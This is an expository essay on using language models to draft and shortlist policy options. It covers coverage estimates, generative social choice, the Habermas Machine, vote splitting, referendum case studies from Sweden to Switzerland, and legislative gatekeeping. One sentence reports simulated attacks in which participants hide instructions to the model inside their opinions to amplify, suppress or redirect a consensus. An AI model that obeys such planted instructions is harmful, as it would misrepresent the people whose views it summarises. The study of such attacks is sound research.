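An operator can estimate how likely a system's next proposal is to be new. Suppose that 200 runs of a brief on children's apps produce 400 proposals. After merging proposals that differ only in wording, the operator has 60 distinct options, 12 of which appeared only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next proposal will be new is 12/400, or 3%.

To see why, we can remove one of the 400 proposals at random and look for the same option among the other 399. We will find it unless we removed one of the 12 that appeared only once. On this estimate, another 400 proposals would add at most about 12 new options.

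The calculation treats every proposal as an independent draw, but a model that writes two proposals in one run usually won't repeat itself, so counting runs is safer. If the 12 options came from 12 different runs, the next run has about a 6% chance of producing a new option.

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, used a refined version to compare the variety of claims that 27 models make about the world. If *n* is the number of proposals, *f*₁ the number of options seen once and *f*₂ the number seen twice, the estimated chance of something new is

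(*f*₁/*n*) × (*n* − 1)*f*₁ / [(*n* − 1)*f*₁ + 2*f*₂]

If eight of the 60 options appeared twice, this gives 2.99%, almost the same answer.

A low figure means that one model, with one brief and one set of settings, would produce few new options. The 60 options may still omit possible policies, because the estimate cannot account for options that the model never writes. For example, if the brief requires an age check, the figure could fall to zero even though plain labels are still missing from the list.

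Language models can stop giving new answers after covering only a small share of the possible ones. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked models to write about well-known members of various professions. New names soon stopped appearing, yet all the models together had covered only 2% to 24% of the people on the corresponding Wikipedia lists. When asked ten times to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, models gave only Euclid's proof, although mathematicians know at least 200. These tasks differ from proposing policies, and a policy menu doesn't need hundreds of options, but models asked to draft one could also keep repeating the same few.

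Measuring coverage requires an outside list. Suppose a librarian finds 40 proposals on children's apps in party programmes, foreign laws and academic papers, and 26 of them are among the operator's 60. The system has missed 14 of the 40, or 35%, while the Good-Turing figure is still 3%.

### Finding what is missing

Kirsten and colleagues found that different models favour different answers, so using several models helps. It helps less if the models all leave out the same options, and Peter and colleagues found common shifts across eight model families. If someone has written an exclusion into the instructions, using several briefs is a better remedy, especially if members on different sides each write one.

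Asking for alternatives also helps. In Kirsten and colleagues' tests, ten ordinary answers contained between 1.9 and 4 different valid names on average. Every model tested gave more when asked for several names at once or for new ones in follow-up questions. But some models then began to give invalid names, and 71% of one older model's names were invalid. An operator who presses for more policies should therefore expect some that are unlawful or rest on foreign laws that do not exist.

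Searching for published proposals is probably the best first addition, because it does not depend on what a model tends to write. Wright and colleagues found that the variety of claims in models' answers has grown over three years, but the first 40 Google results on a topic still contained at least 18.7% more variety than answers from GPT-5, the best model they tested. Giving models web pages to draw on narrowed the gap. However, the searches ran from the United States, and American topics were among those that gained most. For five of eight other countries, the models' claims also matched the English Wikipedia better than the local-language one. An official in Kazakhstan, for example, would do well to search in Kazakh and Russian too.

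Members of the public can supply options that nobody has published, such as an arrangement that works in one school. But organised groups will send in more than anyone else, and if the operator uses a model to sort the submissions, the model can filter out unusual ones again. Added options can still be dropped when the list is cut to a shortlist, though proportional selection can protect those with few mentions.

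### Compared with a hurried ministry

Lists of policy options drawn up without AI are rarely complete either. A ministry with one adviser and a week to spare may list only its minister's plan and no change. An AI-generated list of 60 options, produced in an afternoon, is a clear gain over that, even if it omits 14 known proposals. RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025) describes a small pilot in which a language model drafted a strategy against violent crime, criticised it in the role of various stakeholders, and then revised it. The result was more detailed than the answer to a simple request, and RAND considers such drafts a better start for discussion than a blank page. The pilot included no count of options and no comparison with a ministry's list, so AI's advantage is plausible but was not measured there.

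A model's omissions are worse than a ministry's in one respect, because other institutions may share them. When a rushed adviser overlooks an option, it is missing from one menu, and the opposition or another ministry may notice. If the adviser, the opposition and other ministries all use similar models, they may all miss the same option. Officials can reduce that risk by writing down their own options before they see the model's, then combining the two lists.

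## Cutting the list: rules for a representative shortlist

Sixty options for regulating children's apps are too many for people to compare, so someone has to cut the list. The operator could keep the options the model wrote most often, which would reflect the model's habits, or pick by hand, which would reflect the operator's own judgement. A third approach starts from people's views and gives each sizeable group places on the shortlist in proportion to its numbers.

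### Choosing from every possible statement

In most voting theory, the candidates are fixed before anyone votes. The 2016 Brexit referendum offered two options, so voters could not choose any arrangement in between. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) instead treats every possible statement on a topic as a candidate. Its method produces a slate, a short list of statements that each express a whole point of view.

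Nobody can rate every possible statement, so the method gives a language model two tasks. In a generative query, the model writes a statement for a group of people. In a discriminative query, it predicts how highly one person would rate a given statement, based on what that person has written.

With 100 people and five places, each place stands for 20 people. The algorithm works like this:

1. The model writes the statement whose 20th-highest rating, among everyone still in the pool, is as high as possible.
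2. The algorithm adds that statement to the slate and removes the 20 people who, according to the predictions, like it most.
3. It repeats both steps with the remaining 80 people, then 60, 40 and 20.

Suppose that 100 parents rate policies on children's apps from 0 to 6, and that only three statements are possible:

| Group | No change | Labels | Blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 parents | 6 | 2 | 0 |
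| 11 parents | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 49 parents | 0 | 2 | 6 |

In each of the first four rounds, the algorithm can find 20 parents who give the same statement a 6. It adds "no change" twice and "blocking" twice. The remaining 20 parents are 9 supporters of blocking and all 11 supporters of labels. Their lowest rating is 3 for blocking, 2 for labels and 0 for no change, so blocking also gets the last place on the shortlist. In practice, statements that share a position would differ in their reasons or details.

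### Balanced justified representation

Fish and colleagues call their standard for a good slate balanced justified representation. Let *n* be the number of people, *k* the number of places and *u*ᵢ(α) person *i*'s rating of statement α. A slate meets the standard if there is a way to assign every person to one statement on it, with *n*/*k* people per statement (rounded up or down), so that no group *S*, statement α and rating θ satisfy all three of these conditions:

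- *S* has at least *n*/*k* members.
- Every member of *S* rates α at θ or higher.
- Every member of *S* rates their assigned statement below θ.

A slate fails if a group large enough to deserve a place on it agrees on a statement, but every member is assigned one they rate lower. For example, it fails if 20 of the 100 parents would all give some statement a 5 and each of them rates their assigned statement below 5. If only 19 parents are in that position, the slate passes.

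The algorithm provably meets this standard if the model answers both kinds of query perfectly. When any 20 people would all rate some statement at θ or higher, all 20 are still in the pool at the start of the first round in which the algorithm removes one of them. That statement's 20th-highest rating in the pool is then at least θ, so the model must write a statement whose 20th-highest rating is at least as high. Everyone the algorithm removes in that round, including at least one of the 20, therefore rates the model's statement at θ or higher.

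The guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because one satisfied member defeats a group's claim. If one of the 20 parents has a statement they would rate 5, the other 19 are too few to have a claim, however badly the slate represents them.

"Balanced" refers to the equal assignments. Without them, a slate of three could give one place to a view that two-thirds of people hold and two places to the remaining third, because everyone would still have a statement they liked.

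The model also has to read enough opinions at once. If it can read only 16 of the 100 at a time, no procedure can guarantee a representative slate of five. One statement might please everybody while, for every possible set of 16 people, another pleases only them. The model might then return a narrow statement every time. Five of those would please at most 80 people, leaving at least 20 with a valid complaint. Fish and colleagues consider such fragmented opinion implausible. If opinions follow some pattern, a random sample is very likely to be enough, and its size need not grow with the population.

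### The trial on abortion policy

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues asked 100 US residents to write about abortion and to rate five example statements. GPT-4o predicted ratings with an average error of 0.93 points on a scale from 0 to 6, and put pairs of ratings in the right order 86.7% of the time. It was poor at finding groups of people who might agree, so the researchers used a clustering program instead.

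Of the five statements in the resulting slate, three favoured abortion rights, one opposed them, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 US residents then rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 participants to each statement so as to maximise the average rating. Eighty-four participants said that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", the top two of seven levels, and only one chose a level below "well".

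The researchers also gave GPT-4o all the original answers and asked it for five statements. That slate satisfied 78 people by the same measure, so most of the success did not depend on the algorithm. The difference was clearer in the size of groups with a complaint. Under the definition, the largest group that preferred a statement from the other slate had five members for the algorithm's slate and nine for the simpler one. Both groups are well short of 20, but this check covered only the ten statements that people had rated.

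The figure of 84 measures how well one statement fits each person. The participants did not say whether the slate as a whole was fair, or whether they would vote to make any of the statements law. An official who wants a policy menu still has to turn five points of view into five options, and no guarantee covers that step.

### Word limits and imperfect answers

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, replaced the fixed number of places with a limit on total words. If 100 people share a slate of 100 words, each person can claim one word, so a group of 30 can claim a 30-word statement. If nine out of ten people hold one opinion and the other holds the opposite, a slate with one short statement for each side would make the two sides look evenly matched. Under the new rule, the nine are entitled to nine-tenths of the text.

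They also worked out what happens when the model predicts ratings wrongly, misses the statement with the most supporters, overestimates how much people like what it has written, or writes less than the word limit allows, as GPT-4o often does. The guarantee then weakens, because a group must be larger and its members worse off before it has a valid complaint. For example, a complaint that normally takes 20 people might take 30, and their assigned statements would have to fall more than one rating level short.

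The algorithm can run without knowing how large the errors are, but an operator who has not measured them cannot tell how strong the slate's guarantee is. Boehmer and colleagues tested their program, PROSE, on four sets of existing text, taken from drug reviews and an online discussion about improving a city. PROSE beat four simpler methods on both satisfaction and proportionality.

### The Habermas Machine

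Other researchers have looked for one statement that a whole group can endorse. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built at Google DeepMind to find such a statement and tested in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. The system is called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people would agree if they could discuss an issue under ideal conditions.

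The participants, usually in groups of five, never talked to each other. Each wrote a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings in a simulated election and showed the group the leading drafts. The members ranked these themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner, which the system used to write new drafts. The members ranked the new drafts, then chose between the original winner and the revised one.

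Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by training one member of each of 75 groups for the role and promising a bonus for statements that the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement 56% of the time. The mediators were not professionals, and neither they nor the machine received criticisms in this comparison. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no difference between the two sets of statements in how fairly they summarised the group's opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

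In three further sets of groups, participants preferred the statement revised in response to criticisms over the original 64% to 68% of the time. Minorities made up 29% of the members on average, and in an analysis of the texts, their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

The process also changed people's views. Among 200 people recruited to reflect the UK population, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Groups that only read and rated each other's opinions did not move closer together. The researchers tested whether slanted statements had pushed people in one direction and found no significant link, although a test on one assembly could easily miss a small effect. An agenda setter who drafts an option this way may therefore change both the menu and the views of the people who help draft the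 option.

Two years later, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) considered how the system could be used in real politics in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*. They point out that the simulated election can only choose among the drafts it receives, and that the original system removed exact duplicates but did nothing else to make the drafts diverse. The predictions may also be less accurate for people who do not write standard English. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) proposes making the drafting fairer by weighing everyone's interests each time the model chooses the next word or part of a word.

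The 2026 assessment also warns that seeking endorsement from a large group might produce short, bland statements. For a town of 1,000 people, it suggests finding common ground at 100 tables of ten, then among clusters of ten tables, then among the clusters. Residents could inspect the text at every stage. But this process could disadvantage a minority that is spread evenly across the tables. A view held by 20% of residents would get one of five places on a representative slate, but at each table only two people in ten would support it, and it would have to stay in the text through three rounds of merging.

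### When a consensus text becomes a final offer

Tessler and colleagues say the system should produce proposals that people can criticise, refine and then approve or reject. Participants in the experiments could do most of this, but a legislature or electorate that receives the finished text has not ranked the other drafts or criticised this one.

If the ratifier can amend the text or send it back, the text is only a first draft. It becomes a take-it-or-leave-it offer when the ratifier must either accept it or keep the fallback, the policy that applies if nothing passes. People may then vote for a text they think mediocre because the fallback is worse. This can happen even if endorsement was high during drafting. The original experimenters acknowledge that people may endorse a group statement because they think the process was fair, without fully agreeing with it.

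Consensus texts can also be too vague to vote on. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) studied a public website where AI agents join discussions on behalf of their users. It compared ten ways of producing one statement from the agents' opinions, and used two language models to judge how representative each statement was and how easily a policymaker could draft from it. No method came top on both. The result is tentative because the study judged only ten discussions and used no human judges, but the conflict is easy to understand. Nearly everyone would support "Children should be safe online", but some would object once the statement specified who has to check children's ages.

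*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas himself did not want discussions designed to end in agreement. An operator can partly meet this objection by sending the ratifier several texts. The runners-up in the simulated election would be a poor choice because they may be slight variations on the winner. A representative slate would show where people disagree.

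### What the guarantee depends on

The number of places on the shortlist can decide whether an option is included. Of the 100 parents in the example, 11 support labels, which is too few to win one of five places. With ten places, a group needs only ten members, so labels are included. The operator can choose the shorter menu innocently, because it is easier to read.

Whoever asks the question decides what people write about. Parents asked how to regulate apps will seldom propose better playgrounds, so even a slate that perfectly represents their answers will omit playgrounds. For the Habermas Machine experiments, a language model drafted the questions and the researchers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. That was sensible in an experiment, but a government could use the same procedure to avoid an awkward subject.

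The guarantee covers only the people whose opinions go into the process. Fish and colleagues matched their participants to the US population by gender and by vote in the 2020 presidential election, but a sample can match on both and still contain too few people from one religion or region. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes slates that represent a set of simulations rather than a sample of people. Such a slate can formally represent the simulations and still misrepresent the public.

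Predictions determine whom the algorithm treats as already represented. If the model wrongly predicts that 20 parents like a statement, the algorithm removes them from the pool and they lose their claim to another place. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) found that models trained on Brazilians' choices between policies predicted their other choices better than the assumption that people always side with their preferred candidate's programme. But Low and colleagues found that opinions agents wrote from stored notes were more alike than opinions that followed an interview on the topic. A slate based on the notes might therefore miss real differences between users.

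Participants can also try to cheat by hiding instructions to the model in their written opinions. Gudiño-Rosero simulated attacks of this kind that aimed to amplify one view, suppress others or redirect the consensus.

For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest a check they call "trust, but verify". After the model produces a slate, participants vote on it and on statements other participants have written. The slate stands only if none of those statements gives a large enough group a valid complaint. This replaces predictions with real votes at the point where errors would do most harm. It cannot reveal a missing option that no participant wrote down, and it does not change the question, the sample or the number of places, all of which the operator sets.

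### A representative slate can omit the majority's choice

Even with perfect predictions and a fair sample, the slate of five in the example leaves out labels. Yet labels would beat no change by 60 votes to 40 and blocking by 51 to 49, which makes them the Condorcet winner. If an official turns the slate into a menu, the parents will choose between no change and blocking, and blocking will win by 60 to 40.

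The algorithm worked as intended. It selects statements that groups of 20 like very much, and only 11 parents rank labels first. Labels win two-way votes because nearly everyone else ranks them second. A shortlist that rewards strong support from separate groups can easily leave out this kind of compromise.

The Habermas Machine would do better here if one of its drafts proposed labels and it correctly predicted how the parents would rank the drafts. Its simulated election uses the Schulze method, which always selects a Condorcet winner if there is one. The ratifier would then receive a single text proposing labels, with no sign that 49 parents wanted something stricter and 40 wanted nothing at all.

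*United for change* (Elkind, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) has a different goal, which is to find the proposal with the most support against the status quo. It studies how people can do this by forming coalitions around proposals they prefer to the status quo. In the example, this would not produce a single winner, because labels and blocking would each get 60 votes against no change.

An operator who wants a shortlist to reflect the range of opinion fairly and also have a good chance of including the majority's choice has to work on each goal separately. One way is to draw up the representative slate, ask participants to rank its options along with a few compromises between them, and add any option that beats each of the others in two-way comparisons. For the 100 parents, this would put labels back on the menu and make it one option longer.

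## Choosing how many options to offer: split votes and missing alternatives

Adding an option to a menu can defeat the change most people want. Suppose 100 people vote on labels for children's apps, and labels beat no change by 60 to 40. Now suppose the menu offers two versions of the labels, one that expires after three years and one that expires after five, and each person votes for a single option. The three-year version gets 32 votes, the five-year version gets 28, and no change wins with 40.

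This example uses plurality rule, under which the option with the most votes wins even without a majority. The sixty people who wanted labels lost because they disagreed about an expiry date, an effect political scientists call vote splitting.

### Clones

The economist Nicolaus Tideman defined the problem formally in 1987. Options are clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing a clone never changes the result, except that another clone may win in its place.

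*Cloning in Elections* (2014) reports that Tideman checked the well-known voting rules and found only one that passed. When there is a single winner, that rule is instant-runoff voting. Voters rank the options, the option with the fewest first choices drops out, and its votes go to those voters' next choices. This repeats until one option remains. In the example, the five-year version drops out, its 28 votes go to the three-year version, and labels win by 60 to 40.

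Tideman also designed a rule called Ranked Pairs, which he and Thomas Zavist later fixed so that it passed completely. It accepts the results of two-way votes one at a time, starting with the largest margin, and skips any result that would complete a majority cycle. The option at the top of the resulting order wins. The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses to choose among its drafts, also passes.

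Adding a similar option can split the original's vote under plurality, but under the Borda count it can help the original win. Each voter ranks the options and gives each one a point for every option ranked below it. Suppose that 60 people prefer no change and 40 prefer labels, so no change wins by 60 points to 40. An official then adds a second version of labels that everyone likes slightly less than the first. No change now earns two points from each of the 60, for a total of 120. The first version of labels earns one point from each of the 60 and two from each of the 40, so it wins with 140 points even though only a minority ranks it first.

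Splitting a vote on purpose used to take some effort, because someone had to draft the rival text and find people to back it. Now an operator can get ten versions of a bill from a language model in minutes. Duplicates also appear unintentionally. In the earlier example, the operator reduced 400 proposals on children's apps to 60 options by merging those that differed only in wording. An official who skipped that step and took the most common outputs could easily offer three versions of a labeling proposal and one option to change nothing.

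Merging options based on wording alone is risky, because whether two options are clones depends on how people rank them. Labels with and without identity cards may share nearly all their text, but Bolat, in the three-member committee, ranks "no change" between them, so they are not clones.

Two options are perfect clones if every voter ranks them next to each other, but in a large electorate somebody will nearly always rank a third option between two similar ones. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) therefore studied near-clones and measured how many voters put another option between the two. None of the 1,070 Scottish local elections in the study had perfect clones, even though parties often ran several candidates. The study also covered 2,581 votes from the Habermas Machine experiments, in each of which five people ranked four statements written by a language model.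 Perfect clones appeared in 36.5% of those votes, compared with 17.3% for random rankings. Similar texts are only part of the reason, since in many groups all five people gave the same or nearly the same ranking.

Delemazure then removed statements to see whether the result changed. The first column of figures covers pairs that only one person in five ranked apart:

| Voting rule | Pairs of near-clones where removing one made no difference | Votes in which removing a losing statement could not change the winner |
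|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff | 85% | 90% |
| Ranked Pairs | 83% | 95% |
| Plurality | 73% | 74% |
| Borda | 71% | 78% |

The better rules help, but they don't guarantee protection against near-clones. Under instant-runoff voting, Ranked Pairs and the Schulze method, removing one of two near-clones can change the result when there are four or more options, no matter how few voters rank another option between the two. But when there is a Condorcet winner, which Delemazure notes is usual in large elections, Ranked Pairs and Schulze elect it however many losing options are on the menu.

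Instant-runoff voting lacks that last property. Of the 100 parents in the shortlist example, 40 rank no change first and labels second, 49 rank blocking first and labels second, and 11 rank labels first and blocking second. Labels are the Condorcet winner, but they are eliminated first because they have only 11 first choices, and blocking then wins by 60 to 40. An operator who chooses a voting rule only to prevent problems from duplicate options may therefore pick one that eliminates the compromise.

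### Adding and deleting options

An agenda setter can also change the result with options that do not resemble each other. In 1992 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick described an election chair who tries to make a favourite win by adding options from a reserve list or deleting options from the menu. *A Richer Understanding of the Complexity of Election Systems* explains that later researchers also considered a chair who tries to stop a particular option from winning.

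*Candidate nomination for Condorcet-consistent voting rules* (2025) summarises results showing that adding options never helps the chair's favourite if only a Condorcet winner can win. A favourite that loses a two-way vote still loses it after other options are added. Deleting the option that beats the favourite can work, however, because no voting rule can elect an option that is not on the ballot. The chair can easily calculate which options to delete.

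Under some voting rules, the chair's calculation is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly as the number of options grows. *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (2008) counts this as resistance to control. Llull and Copeland voting both score an option by the two-way votes it wins but treat ties differently.

This is weak protection for a policy menu. A problem is NP-hard if its worst cases are hard, even if most ordinary cases are easy. Policy menus are also short. A chair picking up to five options from a list of 60 has just under six million possible menus, and a computer given the voters' rankings can try them all. *Elections with Few Voters* (Chen, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2014) found that in small electorates, such as committees, the difficulty varies much more between voting rules, and some problems become easy.

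A chair is probably limited more by not knowing voters' preferences than by the difficulty of the calculation. The standard model assumes that the chair knows every voter's preferences, as *Control Complexity in Bucklin, Fallback, and Plurality Voting* (2012) points out. A real operator has at best a good poll or a language model's predictions of how people would rate each option.

### Sweden's three ways to end nuclear power

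On 23 March 1980, a year after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in the United States, Swedes chose among three options, called lines, in an advisory referendum on nuclear power. According to Vattenfall's *The Chernobyl plant*, Lines 1 and 2 both promised to phase out nuclear power as fast as the need for electricity allowed. Line 2 also called for public ownership. Line 3 would have kept only the six reactors then operating and closed them within about ten years. The Christian Science Monitor's *Sweden's vote for -- and against -- nuclear power* reported at the time that none of the options allowed more than the 12 reactors already built or under construction.

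Line 2 won 39.1% of the vote, Line 3 won 38.7% and Line 1 won 18.9%, with 3.3% of ballots blank (Statistics Sweden, 1980). Line 2 finished 22,433 votes ahead of Line 3. If slightly more than that number of Line 2 supporters had switched to Line 1 because they disliked public ownership, Line 3's fast phase-out would have come first, even though 58% of voters would still have chosen a slower one.

Parliament set the options in a special law, and one or two parties backed each line. Folkkampanjen, an anti-nuclear campaign and so not a neutral source, calls the three-way choice political manipulation. People who wanted to keep nuclear power for good had at least as much reason to complain, because no line offered that. Nearly 97% of the ballots supported some kind of phase-out, but we can't tell from that figure how many voters wanted one.

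The evidence of support for the missing option comes mostly from long after 1980. In surveys from around 2016, just under 30% of Swedes wanted to continue with nuclear power and more than half wanted a long-term phase-out, according to Holmberg (2023). So the missing option could attract a substantial minority, but we can't tell from opinion 36 years later how much of the vote it would have won in 1980.

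### One model for divided republicans

Australia's referendum of 6 November 1999 offered a single reform, a republic whose president would need the approval of two-thirds of the federal parliament. Voters rejected it by 54.9% to 45.1%. A convention of 152 delegates, half elected and half appointed, had backed that model the year before. The delegates favoured a republic in principle by 89 votes to 52, but they disagreed about how to choose a president. Many republicans outside the convention wanted a directly elected president, and some of them voted no in the referendum.

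Polls at the time showed a majority for a republic in principle. That majority does not prove that the choice of model defeated the republic, as critics of the ballot concluded, because another model might also have lost. Suppose that 30 voters in 100 want a president chosen by parliament, 30 want an elected president and 40 want to keep the monarchy. If each group of republicans prefers the monarchy to the other group's model, the monarchy beats either model by 70 to 30, even though 60 voters want a republic.

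This differs from vote splitting over an expiry date, because a better ballot could not have produced a republic that a majority wanted. Whether Australians resembled these 100 voters depends on how many supporters of parliamentary appointment would have accepted an elected president. The 1999 ballot did not measure this, but a menu with both models would at least have let them express a view.

### The option Scotland did not vote on

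There is much better evidence about the option missing from Scotland's 2014 independence referendum, in which 55.3% voted no. Many Scots had wanted something in between, known as "devo max", in which the Scottish Parliament would control nearly everything except defence and foreign affairs.

In the 2013 Scottish Social Attitudes survey, 31% preferred independence, 32% devo max and 25% the existing arrangement, while 8% wanted the UK government to make all decisions for Scotland. The survey also asked for second preferences, and John Curtice calculates in *What Does Scotland Think About More Devolution?* (What Scotland Thinks) that devo max would have beaten both independence and the existing arrangement, with just over 60% each time. *The option not on the table* (Ormston and Curtice, 2013) reports a similar pattern in a February 2012 poll. On these figures, devo max was probably the Condorcet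 winner.

Adding devo max to the ballot might not have been enough for it to win. If the 8% had backed the existing arrangement, that option would have had 33%, devo max 32% and independence 31%. Those gaps are too small to establish the order from a survey, so any of the three could have come first under plurality voting.

The Scottish Government preferred independence but was willing to add a second question to the ballot if there was enough demand, while the UK government pressed for one question. The order that gave the Scottish Parliament the power to hold the vote allowed only a single question on independence and no other Scottish referendum on the same day (Moore (2013), in *Opening Speech by the Secretary of State for Scotland*).

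Both governments had consulted the public. Of the 21,281 people and groups who commented on a second question in the Scottish consultation, 62% opposed it and 32% supported it (the Scottish Government's *'Your Scotland, Your Referendum'*, 2012). But respondents chose themselves, and two organised campaigns supplied text against the idea. In a telephone poll of 1,005 people in January 2012, 59% wanted the referendum to test support for devo max and 37% wanted a single question (Ipsos' *Scots back inclusion of 'Devolution Max' question in referendum*). An official who decides what goes on a menu by counting consultation replies could mistake the respondents' views for the public's.

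There was still a reasonable case for leaving devo max off the ballot. Respondents on both sides of the consultation were unsure what it meant. Some opponents feared it would "split the yes vote", and others asked what would happen if both proposals won a majority. Support was also shallower than the headline figures suggest, since a slight majority in the 2013 survey wanted the basic rate of income tax to stay the same as in England. Shortly before the vote, the main pro-union parties promised more powers if Scots voted no, so some people may have voted no hoping to get part of devo max.

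In the 2016 Brexit referendum, the "Leave" option did not specify whether the United Kingdom would stay in the EU's single market or customs union, so supporters of incompatible plans could all vote for it. Separate options would have divided them. An official can therefore try to help a reform by leaving it vague, or try to defeat it by offering several precise versions.

### Two votes on New Zealand's flag

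New Zealand used two referendums on its flag to separate the choice among reforms from the choice between reform and no change. In late 2015 voters ranked alternative flags, and in March 2016 they chose between the winner and the current flag, so in the second vote they knew exactly what the change would be.

The public had sent in 10,292 flag designs. An official panel cut them to 40, and a later cut left four. After a social media campaign, New Zealand's Parliament added a fifth, Red Peak. Two of the five were the same Kyle Lockwood design in different colours, a real example of near-clones. Together they took 81.8% of first preferences. The red, white and blue version led by 41.6% to 40.2%, but the black, white and blue version won with 50.6% after transfers. Ranking kept the two from splitting the vote, but including both used up a place that another design could have had.

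The current flag then won by 56.7% to 43.3%. Turnout rose from 48.8% in the first vote to 67.8% in the second, so many people who voted on whether to change the flag had not helped choose the alternative.

Low turnout in the first stage can change the result. If all 100 parents vote in the first stage, between labels and blocking, labels win by 51 to 49 and then beat no change by 60 to 40. If the 40 supporters of no change skip that vote because they dislike both reforms, blocking wins it by 49 to 11 and then beats no change by 60 to 40, which gives those 40 parents the result they like least.

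### The Swiss deciding question

Swiss voters can decide between a citizens' proposal, parliament's alternative and current law on a single day. When citizens propose a constitutional change through a popular initiative, parliament may put a counter-proposal beside it. International IDEA's *Which institutions can propose an alternative* says this usually happens when the government and parliament find an initiative too radical but accept that the issue is important. Counter-proposals tend to fall between the initiative and current law.

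The ballot asks voters whether they approve the initiative, whether they approve the counter-proposal, and which they prefer if both pass. They may approve both. On 8 March 2026 they voted on two proposals to protect the supply of cash, and blue News' *What the cash referendum is about* warned that the differences between them were not immediately apparent. The initiative failed with 45.6% of the vote, while more than 73% approved the counter-proposal (Bloomberg's *Swiss Put Cash Into Constitution to Guard Against Its Demise* (2026)). These figures mean that at least about 19% of voters approved both. If the ballot had allowed only one choice, these voters would have had to choose between the proposals, splitting their support.

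The counter-proposal also won the deciding question, with 62.6% (Šedová, 2026, *Swiss reject “cash initiative” but support constitutional guarantee of cash supply*). This result had no effect because the question counted only if both proposals passed.

The 100 parents can vote in the same way. Suppose that blocking is the initiative and labels are the counter-proposal:

| Question | Votes | Result |
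|---|---|---|
| Do you accept blocking? | 60 yes (49 + 11), 40 no | passes |
| Do you accept labels? | 60 yes (49 + 11), 40 no | passes |
| Which do you prefer if both pass? | labels 51 (40 + 11), blocking 49 | labels become law |

The 40 parents who voted no to both proposals decide the third question. With three options and honest answers, this ballot always selects the Condorcet winner if there is one. If that winner is a reform, it passes its own vote and beats the other reform if both pass. If it is no change, both proposals fail.

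Voters can still defeat it by voting tactically. If the 49 supporters of blocking vote against labels, labels get only 11 votes and only blocking passes. Supporters of no change could prevent this by voting for labels, which would then pass with 51 votes, but they would have to anticipate the tactic.

Constitutional changes in Switzerland also need a majority of cantons, the country's member states, so the people and the cantons may prefer different proposals on the third question. If they do, the constitution requires adding each proposal's percentage of the popular vote to its percentage of the cantons' votes, and the proposal with the higher total becomes law (Swiss Confederation, 1999). For example, if labels win 52% of the people and 44% of the cantons, their total is 96, and blocking becomes law with 48 plus 56, or 104.

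### Choosing a format

An operator needs to know how people rank the options before choosing a format, and can proceed like this:

1. Write out every option on the shortlist in enough detail for people to know what they would be approving. Then ask a representative sample of the ratifier to rank them, including no change. In a legislature, ask all the members.
2. Merge options that nearly everyone ranks side by side. Leave a detail such as the expiry date to a later decision or a separate question.
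3. If one reform clearly beats all the others, offer it against no change. The ballot is simple and no vote can split, but everything depends on the sample. If the operator has misread it, voters cannot choose the reform they would have preferred.
4. If two or three different reforms have serious support, put them on one ballot with no change. Use Ranked Pairs or Schulze, or, for two reforms, the three Swiss questions. This keeps a compromise available, at the cost of a harder ballot and more room for tactics. A single vote for one option would be simpler, but it invites vote splitting.
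5. If there are more reforms than people can compare in one sitting, hold two votes, with the choice among reforms first. People then have time to study the finalist. The risk is that an unrepresentative group turns up for the first vote and picks the wrong one.

Asking "whether" before "which" spares everyone the work of comparing reforms if most people want no change. But, as with Brexit, people would approve a change before knowing what it was. It would also mislead voters like those in the Australian example, 60 of whom would say yes to a republic although 70 would reject whichever model was then proposed.

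Whatever the format, the operator should publish the options it dropped, with reasons, before the menu is final. Red Peak returned to New Zealand's ballot because all 40 designs, including the rejected ones, were public and its supporters persuaded Parliament within weeks. A fixed rule, such as restoring any option that gathers a set number of signatures, would give the same chance to supporters who are less skilled at publicity.

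## Keeping options from reaching a vote: gatekeeping in legislatures and in AI drafting

Even a representative shortlist in a sound format can lose an option if someone has the power to block it before the vote. Political scientists call this gatekeeping, or negative agenda power, and distinguish it from proposal power, the power to force an option to a vote. A gatekeeper cannot pass a new policy but can keep the current one in place, even when a majority wants to change it.

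The classic gatekeepers are US congressional committees, which receive nearly every bill before the full chamber does. Woodrow Wilson, then a young scholar, called them "dim dungeons of silence" in 1885.

### When a gatekeeper blocks a bill

Arthur Denzau and Robert Mackay published the standard model of gatekeeping in 1983. Suppose policies run from 0 to 100, the median legislator wants 50, and the committee chair wants 30. Everyone prefers policies closer to their own ideal. The legislature works under an open rule, so members can amend any bill the chair releases. Someone will propose changing the bill to 50, and nothing can beat 50 in a two-way vote, so every bill ends at 50 regardless of where it started.

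The chair is effectively choosing between current policy and 50. The chair's ideal is 30, which is 20 points from 50, so the chair blocks every bill when current policy is less than 20 points from 30, or between 10 and 50.

If current policy is 38, the chair is 8 points from their ideal and would be 20 points away after a vote, so the chair blocks the vote. The median legislator and everyone who wants a higher figure would have chosen 50 over 38. The chair would also like to change the policy, for example by lowering the figure to 34, but cannot risk releasing a bill that proposes this.

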